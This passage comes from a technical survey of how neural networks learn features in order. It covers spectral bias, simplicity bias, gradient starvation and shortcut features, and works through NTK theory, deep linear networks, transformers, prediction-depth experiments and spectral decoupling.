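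For two-layer networks with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, researchers have derived spectral bias from the neural tangent kernel. The kernel's eigenvectors are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves, and *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that the network learns the lower-frequency ones faster. The paper also found that two-layer networks without bias terms, the adjustable constants normally added to each neuron's inputs, can't learn certain simple, low-frequency functions at all. According to *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), later proofs covered inputs that are not evenly spread. *Theory of the Frequency Principle for General Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ma and colleagues, 2019) takes a different approach and proves theorems for networks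 with many layers, covering the start, middle and end of training.

These results don't guarantee the order in every case. *Machine Learning from a Continuous Viewpoint* (2019) analyses a kernel whose eigenvalues are proportional to

h²k² exp(−h²k²/2)

where k is the frequency of a wave and h is a constant of the setup. The eigenvalues eventually fall as k increases, but at low frequencies they rise. If h is 0.3, for example, frequency 5 has an eigenvalue more than eight times that of frequency 1. In one of the paper's examples, the network did learn frequency 5 before frequency 1. To apply the exponential formula, researchers need the eigenvalues themselves, and frequency is only a usually good guide to them.

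The strength of spectral bias also depends on the activation function. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that the bias is weaker with ReLU, which produces sharp bends, than with smooth functions such as tanh. It also notes that rapidly varying errors often remain after the loss has practically stopped falling. A flat loss curve therefore doesn't prove that the network has learned every feature.

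### The theorem on availability

Spectral bias concerns how quickly a function varies, but the amplification experiments changed only the scale of a feature. Hermann and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to analyse the effect of scale too. They proved that, by one measure, two-layer ReLU networks are biased towards the more amplified feature, while two-layer linear networks are not.

The proof assumes a fully connected network wide enough for the kernel to stay fixed, and classes that each form a very tight cluster. With amplifications a₁ and a₂, one cluster is centred on (a₁μ₁, a₂μ₂) and the other on the negative of that point. The kernel of a linear network is the dot product of two inputs. The ReLU kernel also depends on the angle between them, through a function that Hermann and colleagues approximate with a quadratic to make the calculation possible. For inputs at right angles,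 the quadratic gives 0.27 and the exact function gives 0.32.

A network's bias between two features can be measured by how the shape of its prediction function would change if the amplification of one feature changed slightly. The method computes the alignment between the original and altered prediction functions, ignoring overall scale, and takes its derivatives with respect to each feature's amplification. The network is biased if the derivatives differ in size between the two features, and the lowest order at which they differ determines the direction of the bias.

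In the linear case, the kernel has only one eigenfunction (the counterpart of an eigenvector for a continuous range of inputs) with an eigenvalue above zero. Changing an amplification therefore rescales the predictions without changing their shape, and all the derivatives are zero. The ReLU kernel has two such eigenfunctions, which mix in different proportions when an amplification changes. The derivatives for the two features are the same size up to the eighth order. At the ninth, their difference is

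C(a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²)

where C is positive. The network is therefore more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of a and μ. For features of equal predictivity, that is always the more amplified one. Between a proxy with a predictivity of 85% (μ = 1.04) and an intended feature with 90% (μ = 1.28), the rule favours the proxy once its amplification is about 1.24 times as large.

That threshold is only a rough guide to the experiments. In very tight clusters, both features are almost always right, so the proof doesn't really cover the unreliable features that the rule is meant to compare. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* calls the assumption of small covariance "somewhat risky", because examples in real clusters are scattered. Also, a difference that first appears in a ninth derivative shows the direction of a bias but gives little idea of its size.

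The result for linear networks is narrower than "no bias." The single eigenfunction gives each feature a weight of a²μ. Two features with the same μ and amplifications of 3 and 1 therefore have weights in a ratio of nine to one, and the network follows the amplified feature whenever they disagree. In the experiments, the classes overlapped, so a network with the wrong weights made errors on the training data, and training could correct the weights. That would explain why linear networks showed little bias there, though this reason differs from the one in the proof.

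The theorem describes a bias in the function the network has when training finishes, not in how fast it learns. The two eigenvalues of the simplified ReLU kernel are equal, so the network fits both eigenfunctions at the same rate.

### Deep linear networks learn in steps

So far the kernel has stayed fixed. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) solves a case in which it changes. A deep linear network still computes only a weighted sum of its inputs, but it learns differently because its layers' weights are multiplied together.

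They break the relationship between inputs and labels down into *modes*. A mode pairs one direction in the inputs with one direction in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two go together in the training data. In a network with one hidden layer, let a be the weight from the input direction to the hidden layer and b the weight from there to the output direction. The network has learned the mode when the product u = ab equals s. If a and b start out equal,

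τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is 1 divided by the learning rate. The error is s − u, and the factor 2u does the job of the kernel's eigenvalue. With small starting weights, this factor is close to zero, so at first almost nothing happens. As u grows, learning speeds up, until the error runs out. The result is a long plateau followed by a sudden rise.

The table applies their solution to two modes, both starting at u = 0.000001.

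| Share of the mode learned | Strong mode (s = 2) | Weak mode (s = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.1τ | 5.8τ |
| 90% | 4.2τ | 8.0τ |

When the network has learned 90% of the strong mode, it has learned only 0.4% of the weak one. In general, the time needed to learn a mode is roughly proportional to 1/s.

Depth creates this order. Saxe and colleagues assume that the inputs vary equally in all directions, so there are no differences in amplification and a single-layer linear network would reduce the error of every mode at the same relative rate. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) draws the same contrast between smooth exponential learning in shallow networks and abrupt stages in deep ones. The labels don't affect a fixed kernel, but they help determine s, so a deep linear network learns an input direction sooner if that direction is more closely tied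 to the labels. A feature's predictivity can therefore influence how early a network learns it as well as how useful it is.

The exact solution requires small starting weights that line up with the modes. Simulations from small random weights followed nearly the same curves, as did a tanh network on the same task. Saxe and colleagues warn that the match with the tanh network probably depends on the task.

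Later work has tested whether networks still learn in steps when the training method changes. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026), deep linear networks still learned their modes in order of strength when each update used only a sample of the data, but took longer. However, *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that a simplified version of Muon, an optimizer that evens out the size of an update across its different directions, removed the step-by-step order in deep linear networks. A forecast based only on the data and the architecture could therefore get the order wrong.

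Nonlinear networks can go through similar plateaus. Paren describes earlier work in which standard networks learned parities suddenly, after gradual progress that didn't show up in the loss. Learning in the earlier layers can also change what the later layers have to learn. *Deep frequency principle towards understanding why deeper learning is faster* (2020) reports that in deeper networks, the function left for the last hidden layer varies more slowly, even when the overall task is a parity. Measuring the starting kernel would miss both effects.

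### Transformers

Text consists of discrete symbols, so researchers usually study transformers in terms of *sensitivity*. A function's sensitivity at a given string is the number of positions where changing the symbol changes the output. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity, and a constant function has none.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that for long enough inputs, a transformer with random parameters is practically certain to compute a function with zero sensitivity at some strings. In its experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training. Surprisingly, the paper predicts that transformers should be effectively unable to learn the function that returns the first symbol of a string. This function is easy to describe, and a single weighted sum can compute it, but changing the first symbol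 always changes the answer, so its sensitivity is never zero. If the prediction is right, a function that is easy for one architecture to learn can be very hard for another.

*Trapped by simplicity* describes how this bias can lead transformers to the wrong rule. When the inputs contain errors, the best available guess is usually less sensitive to its inputs than the true function, because it averages over the possible errors. A transformer biased towards low sensitivity tends to learn that guess instead of the true function. Across 3,200 randomly generated functions, transformers did worse when the gap in sensitivity between the true function and the best guess was larger.

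Most of this work is about which functions transformers compute, and it gives less evidence about the order in which they learn them. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) separates these questions, describing spectral bias as an effect of training dynamics that is related to simplicity bias but different from it. *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025) proves, under assumptions about attention, that an already trained transformer's internal representations become smoother as its context grows. This result concerns neither question, and no parameters change as the context grows. The paper also leaves open how training would produce the attention patterns it assumes.

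### From learned first to relied on

A small version of the Spanish-code example shows how the feature a network learns first can differ from the one it finally uses. Suppose a linear classifier receives two numbers for each text. The first is +3 for Spanish and −3 for English, and the second is +1 for code and −1 for prose. The classifier starts with zero weights and trains with squared loss to output +1 for code and −1 for prose.

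If all the code in training is Spanish and all the prose is English, language and code follow the same pattern across the training examples, so the classifier fits them together, at the same speed. It still relies mostly on language because the language input has larger values. Training ends with weights of 0.3 for language and 0.1 for code. A Spanish essay has inputs of 3 for language and −1 for code, so its output is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the classifier calls it code.

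Now suppose that 5% of the training texts are counterexamples, split equally between Spanish prose and English code. There are then two patterns to learn, with eigenvalues of about 9.83 and 0.17 if the loss is averaged over the texts. After fitting the fast pattern, the classifier labels 95% of the training texts correctly and gives a Spanish essay an output of about 0.75. Its remaining errors on the counterexamples slowly shift the weights. The output for the Spanish essay takes about seven times as long to reach zero as the classifier took to fit 99% of the fast pattern. With further training, that output approaches −1, and the classifier uses code alone.

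The designer would have a language classifier if training stopped early and a code classifier if it continued. The eigenvalues determine the order in which the features are fitted, but the feature the network finally adopts also depends on the counterexamples and the length of training. Other networks may keep relying on the easier feature even after more training. With the usual loss for classifiers, an easy feature can reduce the error so far that little gradient remains for learning the others, an effect known as gradient starvation. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* argues that a feature shared by a large cluster of examples can also keep its influence after the network has converged.

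Fine-tuned language models provide further evidence that the strongest component may not be the proxy. *Shortcuts in the Tail* (2026) breaks the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights into directions and discards the weaker ones. This reduced the measured shortcut bias by 23% to 68% across all 12 combinations of model and dataset, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The best results came from keeping only the strongest 5% to 20% of the directions. This means that much of the shortcut's influence in these models came from the weaker directions. The result doesn't contradict the theory of learning speed, because a direction's strength after training doesn't show when the model learned it.

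## Learning functions in order of increasing complexity

The equations for learning speed apply to very wide networks, linear networks and small worked examples. To find out whether ordinary networks also learn in a predictable order, researchers have tracked image classifiers and language models through training. Their results bear on three claims that are often grouped as *simplicity bias*: networks learn simple functions before complex ones (order), they keep using those simple functions later (persistence), and learning a simple function early stops them from learning others (blocking). One claim can hold for a network when the others don't. For instance, the linear classifier that saw 5% counterexamples learned language first but eventually used code alone.

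### How much a linear classifier explains

Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, measured how much of a network's performance early in training a linear classifier could account for. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) updates the network using a small random sample of the data at each step. Comparing accuracies would not be enough to measure this, because two classifiers can both be right 75% of the time on different sets of images.

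They used *mutual information*, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. Let Y be the correct label, F the network's answer and L the linear classifier's answer. With two equally common labels and errors spread evenly between them, a classifier with 75% accuracy provides 0.19 bits about the label, one with 90% accuracy provides 0.53, and a perfect one provides 1. The *conditional* mutual information I(F; Y | L) is how much the network's answer adds for someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer. The part of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains is then

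μ = I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

If the network copies the linear classifier but flips some answers at random, it adds no information, so the last term is zero and the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance. The last term grows as the network gets more examples right that the linear classifier gets wrong.

The researchers tracked μ on four binary classification tasks, with ten random starts for each. Three tasks used images, either of digits or from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs of ten kinds of object. In the fourth, the label depended on a weighted sum plus a sine wave. The table shows how much of the network's performance the linear classifier explained when the network first matched the linear classifier's performance. The last column gives the same measure for a random classifier that is just as accurate but makes unrelated errors.

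| Task | Accuracy of the best linear classifier | Share explained by the linear classifier | Share explained by the random classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| First or last five CIFAR-10 classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Weighted sum plus sine wave | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The random classifier scores above zero because any two classifiers that are usually right will agree on many examples. The linear one scores much higher, so the early network resembled a linear classifier more than it resembled an arbitrary classifier of the same accuracy. But about a fifth to a quarter of the network's performance was already coming from something else. The largest difference, on the first and last five classes, is the least reliable because many linear classifiers do about equally well on that task, and the researchers chose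 one by fitting it to the network's own answers, which makes agreement more likely.

At this stage, the network's predictions on typical inputs were close to those of some linear classifier. Nakkiran and colleagues don't claim that the network itself was linear, since its boundary between the classes could be strongly curved where data were sparse.

To look beyond linear functions, the researchers trained an 18-layer network to distinguish the first five classes from the last five and compared it with convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. The small networks explained 68% to 72% of its performance at the matching point, while equally accurate random classifiers explained 20% to 40%. Each small network accounted for most of the large network's early progress but not its later gains. These two phases were less distinct for the four- and six-layer networks. The researchers suggest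 that the number of layers may be an imperfect measure of simplicity.

### Means and covariances come first

The statistics a network uses can also vary in complexity. The simplest statistics of an image class are the average value of each pixel and the *covariances*, which describe how each pair of pixels varies together. Higher-order statistics describe patterns among three or more pixels. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022) conjectured in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* that classifiers use these statistics in increasing order, and called this the *distributional simplicity bias*.

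They first derived the order for a single artificial neuron. Early in training, its weights point along m, the difference between the averages of the two classes. The weights then turn towards Σ⁻¹m, where Σ is the covariance within the classes. Suppose the class averages differ by 1 on each of two independent inputs with within-class variances of 4 and 1. The neuron first weights the inputs equally, then moves towards a ratio of one to four because the first input is noisier. Fourth-order statistics later shift the weights again.

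The neuron separates the classes with a straight line throughout. It comes to use more information about the data to place that line, but it doesn't learn a more complex kind of function. Learning statistics in order and learning functions in order are therefore different effects, though they can occur together.

To test the conjecture in large networks, Refinetti and colleagues made three imitations of the CIFAR-10 training set. For the crudest, they drew pixels from Gaussian distributions that matched the mean and covariance of each class but had no other structure. The other two came from generative networks and looked increasingly like real photographs. They trained ResNet-18 on each version from the same starting parameters, then tested the trained networks on real photographs.

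For about the first 50 steps, which cover only about an eighth of the training set, the network trained on Gaussian noise was as accurate on real photographs as the one trained on them. The networks trained on the better imitations matched the photograph-trained network for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. A vision transformer also learned in this order. A ResNet-18 pretrained on a larger collection of photographs did too, though faster, so the order doesn't depend on starting from random parameters.

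However, two networks can be equally accurate while using different information. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* describes a more direct test that reverses the design, training on real images and testing on altered ones. The researchers gave images of one class the means and covariances of another, changing the images as little as possible on average. A network that relies on those statistics should assign the altered images to the new class, while one that doesn't use them should do so less often than the 10% expected by chance with ten classes.

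After 1,024 steps, one type of convolutional network assigned over 40% of the altered images to the new class. This figure suggests that higher-order information still mattered for many images, even when the effect was strongest. Edits aimed mainly at the averages had their greatest effect earlier, at about 512 steps. In a second test, the researchers generated images that matched real ones only in their low-order statistics. To a person, these images look nothing like airplanes or cats. Accuracy again peaked earlier on images that matched only first-order statistics than on those that also matched the covariances.

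### Learning order in language models

Language models read text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The frequencies of single tokens and of token pairs are the text equivalents of means and covariances. The same paper tested saved copies of the Pythia language models, which have between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, on artificial text generated from these frequencies. Loss on text that matched only single-token frequencies reached its first low point before loss on text that matched pair frequencies. Both low points came between 64 and 256 training steps, and the results varied very little across random starts.

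*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports that several families of language models learn skills in a similar order. Copying comes first, followed by many simple string operations, extracting facts from a text and working out what pronouns refer to. Logic and simple world knowledge come later, then multi-step arithmetic. The paper attributes this order to complex skills building on simpler ones. If the order holds for new models, a designer could use one model's training history to forecast when another will acquire a skill.

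*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) measures when a model learns to predict individual tokens. The model learns tokens from general text first, then those from reasoning data, and finally those from code, even though training mixes the domains.

This order doesn't show that a classifier would learn "is in Spanish" before "contains code". Predicting the next token of a program is much harder than recognizing that a text is a program, so a model could learn to recognize programs much earlier. The order may also partly reflect frequency, because the late material includes rarer patterns as well as more abstract ones. The image experiments separate complexity from frequency better, since every training image has both low-order and higher-order statistics.

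### Whether early functions persist

In Nakkiran and colleagues' experiments, the amount of performance explained by the linear classifier levelled off after the first phase and didn't fall, even when training continued until the network fitted every training example. They conclude that the network retains the simple classifier.

This is evidence of retained performance, but not necessarily of continued reliance. An equivalent formula for the explained part is

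μ = I(L; Y) − I(L; Y | F)

If the network labels every test example correctly, the linear classifier adds no information about the labels, so the second term is zero and μ takes its highest possible value, I(L; Y), whichever features the network uses. For example, a network that switched from language to code and then classified every test text correctly would appear to have fully retained the language classifier. The plateau is more informative for imperfect networks, because it shows that they kept the simple classifier's predictive information as they learned other things.

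The tests with artificial images do measure reliance on low-order statistics, and they show it falling. Late in training, accuracy on images with only the right low-order statistics often dropped below chance. The drop was small for handwritten digits and simple pictures of clothing, probably because low-order statistics are enough to produce realistic examples of those. A network can therefore keep classifying the same real images correctly while relying less on the statistics it used first.

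Pythia's loss on the artificial text also rose after its early low point, until about step 1,024. It then fell, apparently because the models had begun to infer the token frequencies from earlier parts of each text. In the smaller models, the loss rose again late in training. The paper speculates that more sophisticated features displace the early ones in small models, while large models have room for both.

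Nakkiran and colleagues prove that persistence can protect a network from overfitting in a simplified case. Each input contains one number that agrees with the label in a fraction 1 − p of examples, plus a marker that few other examples share. A linear classifier could memorize the markers and be useless on new inputs. If it starts with small enough weights and there are few examples compared with the number of possible markers, it fits every training example, including the exceptions, but its accuracy on new examples still approaches 1 − p because the markers it used to memorize the exceptions rarely reappear.

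A network can also keep a complicated function if it starts with one, so persistence isn't itself a preference for simplicity. In another of their experiments, two networks started with 88% accuracy on the same noisy training data. One had reached it through 100 ordinary training steps, the other by first fitting extra points with random labels. With further training, the second network fitted the training set but became no more accurate on new data.

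*Delayed generalization*, also known as grokking, is an exception to persistence. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic can fit all their training examples while failing on new ones, then learn the general rule after many more steps on the same data. This also complicates the claim that networks learn simpler functions first, because these networks memorize the answers before they learn a much shorter rule.

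### Prediction depth and early warnings

*Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) measures the difficulty of an image by how many layers a network needs to settle on an answer. At each layer, a *nearest-neighbour readout* finds the 30 training images whose internal representations are most similar to that of the image being classified, and returns their most common label. The *prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which every readout agrees with the network's final answer. Suppose the final answer is "bird" and the readouts at layers 0 to 5 are airplane, airplane, bird, airplane, bird, bird. The prediction depth is 4 rather than 2, because the readout at layer 3 is "airplane".

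In all four datasets tested, networks learned images with low prediction depths earlier on average. An image's prediction depth was also consistent across random initializations and similar architectures. When Baldock and colleagues gave 40% of the training images random labels, the network at first classified the mislabelled images by their original class and only later learned the wrong labels. Within the trained network, readouts from early layers likewise gave these images their original class, while readouts from late layers gave the wrong labels.

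A network can be wrong about images with low depth. For example, it classified some low-depth images of birds flying against a blue background as airplanes. In *Beyond Distribution Shift*, Murali, Puli and colleagues (2023) use low depth as a possible sign that a network is relying on a proxy. They argue that a spurious feature does harm only if it is easier for the network than the intended one. Formally, a spurious feature is harmful if breaking its link with the label would make the labels harder for that network to predict.

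They tested this with pairs of small images stacked one above the other. In training, both images always predicted the label; the top one was the candidate proxy and the bottom one was the intended feature. They then blanked out the top image and measured accuracy. The table gives averages over four runs of ResNet-18. Brackets show the mean prediction depth for each kind of image.

| Candidate proxy | Intended feature | Accuracy without the proxy |
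|---|---|---|
| Photographs (6.8) | Clothing (3.9) | 99.0% |
| Digits (2.2) | Clothing (3.9) | 50.8% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 98.3% |
| Digits (2.2) | Japanese characters (5.0) | 50.5% |
| Photographs (6.8) | Digits (2.2) | 99.5% |
| Characters marked with a white patch (1.1) | Digits (2.2) | 68.8% |

With two classes, accuracy near 50% is chance. The network relied on whichever image had the lower prediction depth, except in the last pair, where the depths were close and the result depended on the random start. The standard deviation for that pair was 20 percentage points, compared with at most 3 for the others. Measuring the depth of each kind of image separately would therefore have predicted the first five results. But most people would guess that digits are easier than photographs, so this is a fairly weak test of how well prediction depth forecasts which image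 a network will rely on.

The experiment also supports a narrower claim than "only if it is easier", because both features were perfectly reliable and differed only in how easy they were to learn. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiment with strings of digits, the network relied on the harder parity feature when the easy one was unreliable enough. If parity had been the spurious feature, it would have done harm despite being harder. How easy a feature is to learn also depends on the network. Murali and colleagues give the example of a white patch whose position reveals the label, which a plain network can use but an architecture that ignores position can't.

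To look for proxies in realistic data, they trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Doctors treat this condition with a chest drain, so a visible drain indicates the diagnosis without being a sign of the disease. The distribution of prediction depths across images had peaks at 4 and 40. Both peaks were present after one pass through the data and stayed nearly constant. Heat maps of the regions influencing the early layers highlighted drains and other irrelevant objects. The trained network ranked a sick patient above a healthy one 94% of the time if the sick patient had a drain, and 74% of the time if not.

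A designer can use such a peak to spot a possible problem long before training finishes, when accuracy would not reveal it. The measurement comes from the training run itself, so it is an early diagnosis rather than an advance prediction. The peak can also be a false alarm, since an easy intended feature produces low depths too. Murali and colleagues treat a peak in the early layers as suspicious mainly when the task should be difficult, and they use heat maps to check what the network is responding to.

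### Whether early learning blocks later learning

Networks often go on to learn more complex functions after a simple one. In the tasks of Nakkiran and colleagues, the linear classifier misclassified between 13% and 42% of examples, so further learning could still reduce the error. Early learning can also make later learning easier. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) analyses functions built from products of inputs. A network can learn x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ one input at a time, because each term adds only one new input to those it has already found. With x₁x₂x₃ alone, it has to find all three at once. The paper defines a function's *leap* as the largest number of new inputs the network has to find at once. It conjectures that training time grows as a power of the total number of inputs, with an exponent that increases with the leap, and proves a version of this for certain two-layer networks.

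Language models provide similar evidence. *Logic Before Language* (2026) reports that training a model on formal derivations before ordinary text helped it acquire later skills faster and better. Its average score on 17 tasks was 87.4%, compared with 77.3% for a model trained only on ordinary text. Another kind of symbolic first stage gave 76.8%, so the content of the first stage mattered. All the models' scores on a grammar test levelled off at about 80% within the first 10 to 25 billion tokens, while their other skills continued to develop.

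The stacked images are different because the easy image already predicted every training label. Once the network used it, little error remained to drive further learning. Blocking would explain the low accuracy without the easy image, but the network may instead have learned the intended feature without using it. Hermann and Lampinen's probes of AlexNet provide more direct evidence, because shape was harder to decode from some layers after training than before.

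## How an easy feature suppresses the others

*Gradient starvation* is the usual explanation for why networks largely ignored the harder image in the stacked pairs. Once an easy feature has reduced the error, the learning signal for other features is lost. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) coined the term for a case in which a feature present in every example slows the learning of one present in only some. *Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) extended the idea to features that differ in how strongly they influence the output.

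### How the error signal disappears

Their account concerns *cross-entropy*, the usual logarithmic loss for classifiers. With two classes, let the label y be +1 or −1 and let the network output a score f. The product m = yf is positive when the network is right, and the probability p that it gives to the correct label is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). A gradient step on this example changes each parameter by

η × (1 − p) × (how strongly m responds to that parameter)

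The factor 1 − p is the remaining error, where p is the network's confidence in the correct label. It multiplies the updates to all the parameters, including those that would extract a feature the network hasn't learned yet. When p rises from 50% to 99%, this factor falls to one-fiftieth of its size.

Suppose again that all the code in the training set is Spanish and all the prose is English. A linear classifier receives two inputs for each text, 3y for language and y for code, where y is +1 for code and −1 for prose. If their weights are w₁ and w₂, m is 3w₁ + w₂. Each step adds 3η(1 − p) to w₁ and η(1 − p) to w₂, so if both start at zero, w₁ is always three times w₂. Language then contributes 9w₂ to m and code contributes w₂, so language supplies 90% of m.

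For very small steps, the score m after training time ηt satisfies m + e^m = 1 + 10ηt. The table compares this classifier with one that receives only the code input.

| Training time ηt | Score m | Remaining error 1 − p | Code weight with both inputs | Code weight with code alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.18 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 10 | 4.57 | 0.010 | 0.46 | 2.18 |
| 100 | 6.90 | 0.0010 | 0.69 | 4.57 |

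By the last row, the code weight is less than a sixth of what it would be without the language input. It keeps growing, but each tenfold increase in training time adds only about 0.23. More training doesn't help with a Spanish essay either, because the ratio of the weights stays at three to one. At ηt = 100, the classifier assigns a 99.6% probability to the essay being code.

Squared loss gave the same three-to-one ratio. Squared loss and cross-entropy differ when the features follow partly different patterns. With squared loss and a fixed kernel, progress on one pattern doesn't affect the others, but with cross-entropy it slows progress on the rest because 1 − p depends on the total score. *Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) reports that a group of unusual inputs kept large errors throughout training with squared loss, whereas with cross-entropy,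 examples that a network classifies confidently and correctly lose their influence on its parameters.

*Beyond the Aggregation Dilemma* (2026) also observed the loss of signal directly, by tracking the gradients reaching different parts of a network that combines several types of data, such as images, about linked items. The dominant type quickly reduced the shared error, and the gradient to the part that processes images, the weaker type, then died away. When the data types also had their own losses, both gradients stayed large.

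### What makes one feature stronger than another

To work out when starvation occurs, Pezeshki and colleagues assume a network wide enough for the neural tangent kernel to stay fixed. For each training example, they list how strongly the output responds to each parameter and multiply the list by the label. These lists form a table, which they break into independent directions with a singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main patterns in a table. They call each direction a *feature* and its singular value s the feature's *strength*. The square of s is an eigenvalue of the kernel on the training examples.

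Let z be the network's response to a feature, which adds up m over the training examples, weighted by how much of the feature each one contains. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j*/d(s_i²) < 0

where the star means the value at the end of training. In words, making feature i stronger leaves the network responding less to feature j. They prove that this happens with two features if the first is stronger and some examples contain a little of both. The proof uses cross-entropy with *weight decay*, a penalty on large weights. If each feature had its own separate examples, neither would affect the other.

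These mathematical features don't have to match the ones a designer would name. In the worked example, language and code always change together, so the decomposition finds only one feature, a three-to-one mixture of the two.

Hermann and colleagues object that strength confounds predictivity with availability. In their synthetic data, moving the centres of the two classes further apart makes a feature more predictive, but it also makes the feature's values larger, which increases strength just as amplification does. If a linear model receives each feature separately, a feature with 85% predictivity needs only about 1.13 times the amplification to be as strong as one with 90%. Strength can therefore help predict which feature will dominate, but it doesn't show whether that feature dominates because it is reliable or because it is easy to extract.

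*Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) uses the term "starve" more loosely. It argues that grammatical patterns starve patterns of meaning in transformers because the loss is much more steeply curved along the directions that encode grammar. But its derivation approximates the loss with a quadratic, and under that approximation the error in each direction shrinks independently. This would explain why a transformer learns meaning later than grammar, but not why learning grammar would slow down the learning of meaning.

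### Spectral decoupling

The remedy that Pezeshki and colleagues propose, *spectral decoupling*, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs. The loss on each example becomes

log(1 + e^(−m)) + (λ/2)f²

where λ sets the size of the penalty. This loss is lowest at the same value of m for every example. With λ = 0.01, that value is about 3.4, a confidence of about 97%, and any further confidence increases the loss. A strong feature that is large in some examples and small in others can't give all of them this score by itself, so the network can reduce the loss further by using other features.

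The spectral decoupling penalty wouldn't help in the worked example. It changes the factor that multiplies both updates, so the weights stop growing sooner but keep their ratio of three to one. The penalty can only work if the features vary separately in at least some of the training data.

In one test, a two-layer network had to separate two classes of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When the points were shifted slightly so that a vertical line could just separate the classes, the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. Training for longer, using a different optimizer and applying several standard penalties on complexity didn't restore the curved boundary, but spectral decoupling did.

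A second test used Colored MNIST, in which each handwritten digit is red or green and the label depends on whether the digit is below five. Colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Ordinary training reached 23.7% accuracy on the test images and spectral decoupling reached 68.4%, compared with 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The two networks trained on coloured digits had both learned the colour rule, since each scored only 9.4% on images that contained colour and no digit, but the one trained with spectral decoupling gave colour less weight when a digit was present.

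However, colour was the more predictive feature in these training data. The researchers had randomized enough labels that the digit matched the label only 75% of the time, so a network that learned the most predictive feature would also have relied on colour. They also tuned the method's settings on the test data, and they treat the result only as a sign that the method can control which features a network learns.

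One test was to tell blond from dark hair in photographs of celebrities, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. Spectral decoupling raised the lowest accuracy of any group from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. This test used a modified version of the penalty, with four settings to tune. Starvation can also be useful, because ignoring weaker features may protect the network from overfitting if the dominant feature still predicts well on new data.

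### Networks that use only the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) designed datasets to test how completely a simple feature can displace others. Their simplest feature is above zero for positive examples and below zero for negative ones. In a *slab* feature, the classes occupy alternating intervals, or slabs, along the number line. They measure a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. The simplest feature needs one piece, a five-slab feature needs four, and a seven-slab feature needs six.

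One dataset combined a single simple feature with 49 five-slab features, each of the 50 sufficient to predict every label. After training, the researchers randomized some features by replacing their values with random draws from other examples, so that these features no longer indicated the label. When they randomized the simple feature, the networks could no longer distinguish the classes. When they randomized all 49 slab features at once, the networks still ranked every positive example above every negative one, and the distribution of their scores hardly changed. Plain, convolutional and recurrent networks all behaved this way. When the researchers removed the simple feature and kept the same number of training examples, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the slab features.

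The same happened with stacked images of a digit, 0 or 1, above a car or a truck. Four large image classifiers relied entirely on the digit. One of them, GoogLeNet, distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicle images alone.

In another dataset, the simple feature was uninformative in 10% of examples, which limited its predictivity to 95%, while the complex seven-slab features were always right. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. They fitted between 98.4% and 99.9% of the training examples, more than the simple feature could explain, so they had apparently memorized many of the uninformative ones. Gradient starvation doesn't fully account for this result, because the uninformative examples still produced errors from which the networks could have learned the slabs.

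Shah, Tamuly and colleagues also proved a version of the effect for a network with one hidden layer. Its weights on the simple feature grow to roughly √d times those on a three-slab feature, where d is the number of inputs, and the slab weights hardly move from their starting values. The proof uses the hinge loss, which is exactly zero once an example's score is high enough, so extreme simplicity bias isn't specific to cross-entropy.

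Such tests are harder to run on ordinary photographs, where nobody has a complete list of the features. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) instead defines simplicity bias as dependence on a small number of directions in the input, and finds it in networks trained on Waterbirds and Imagenette, a small collection of photographs. This shows that the networks discard much of the input, but the few directions they depend on could still carry the intended feature.

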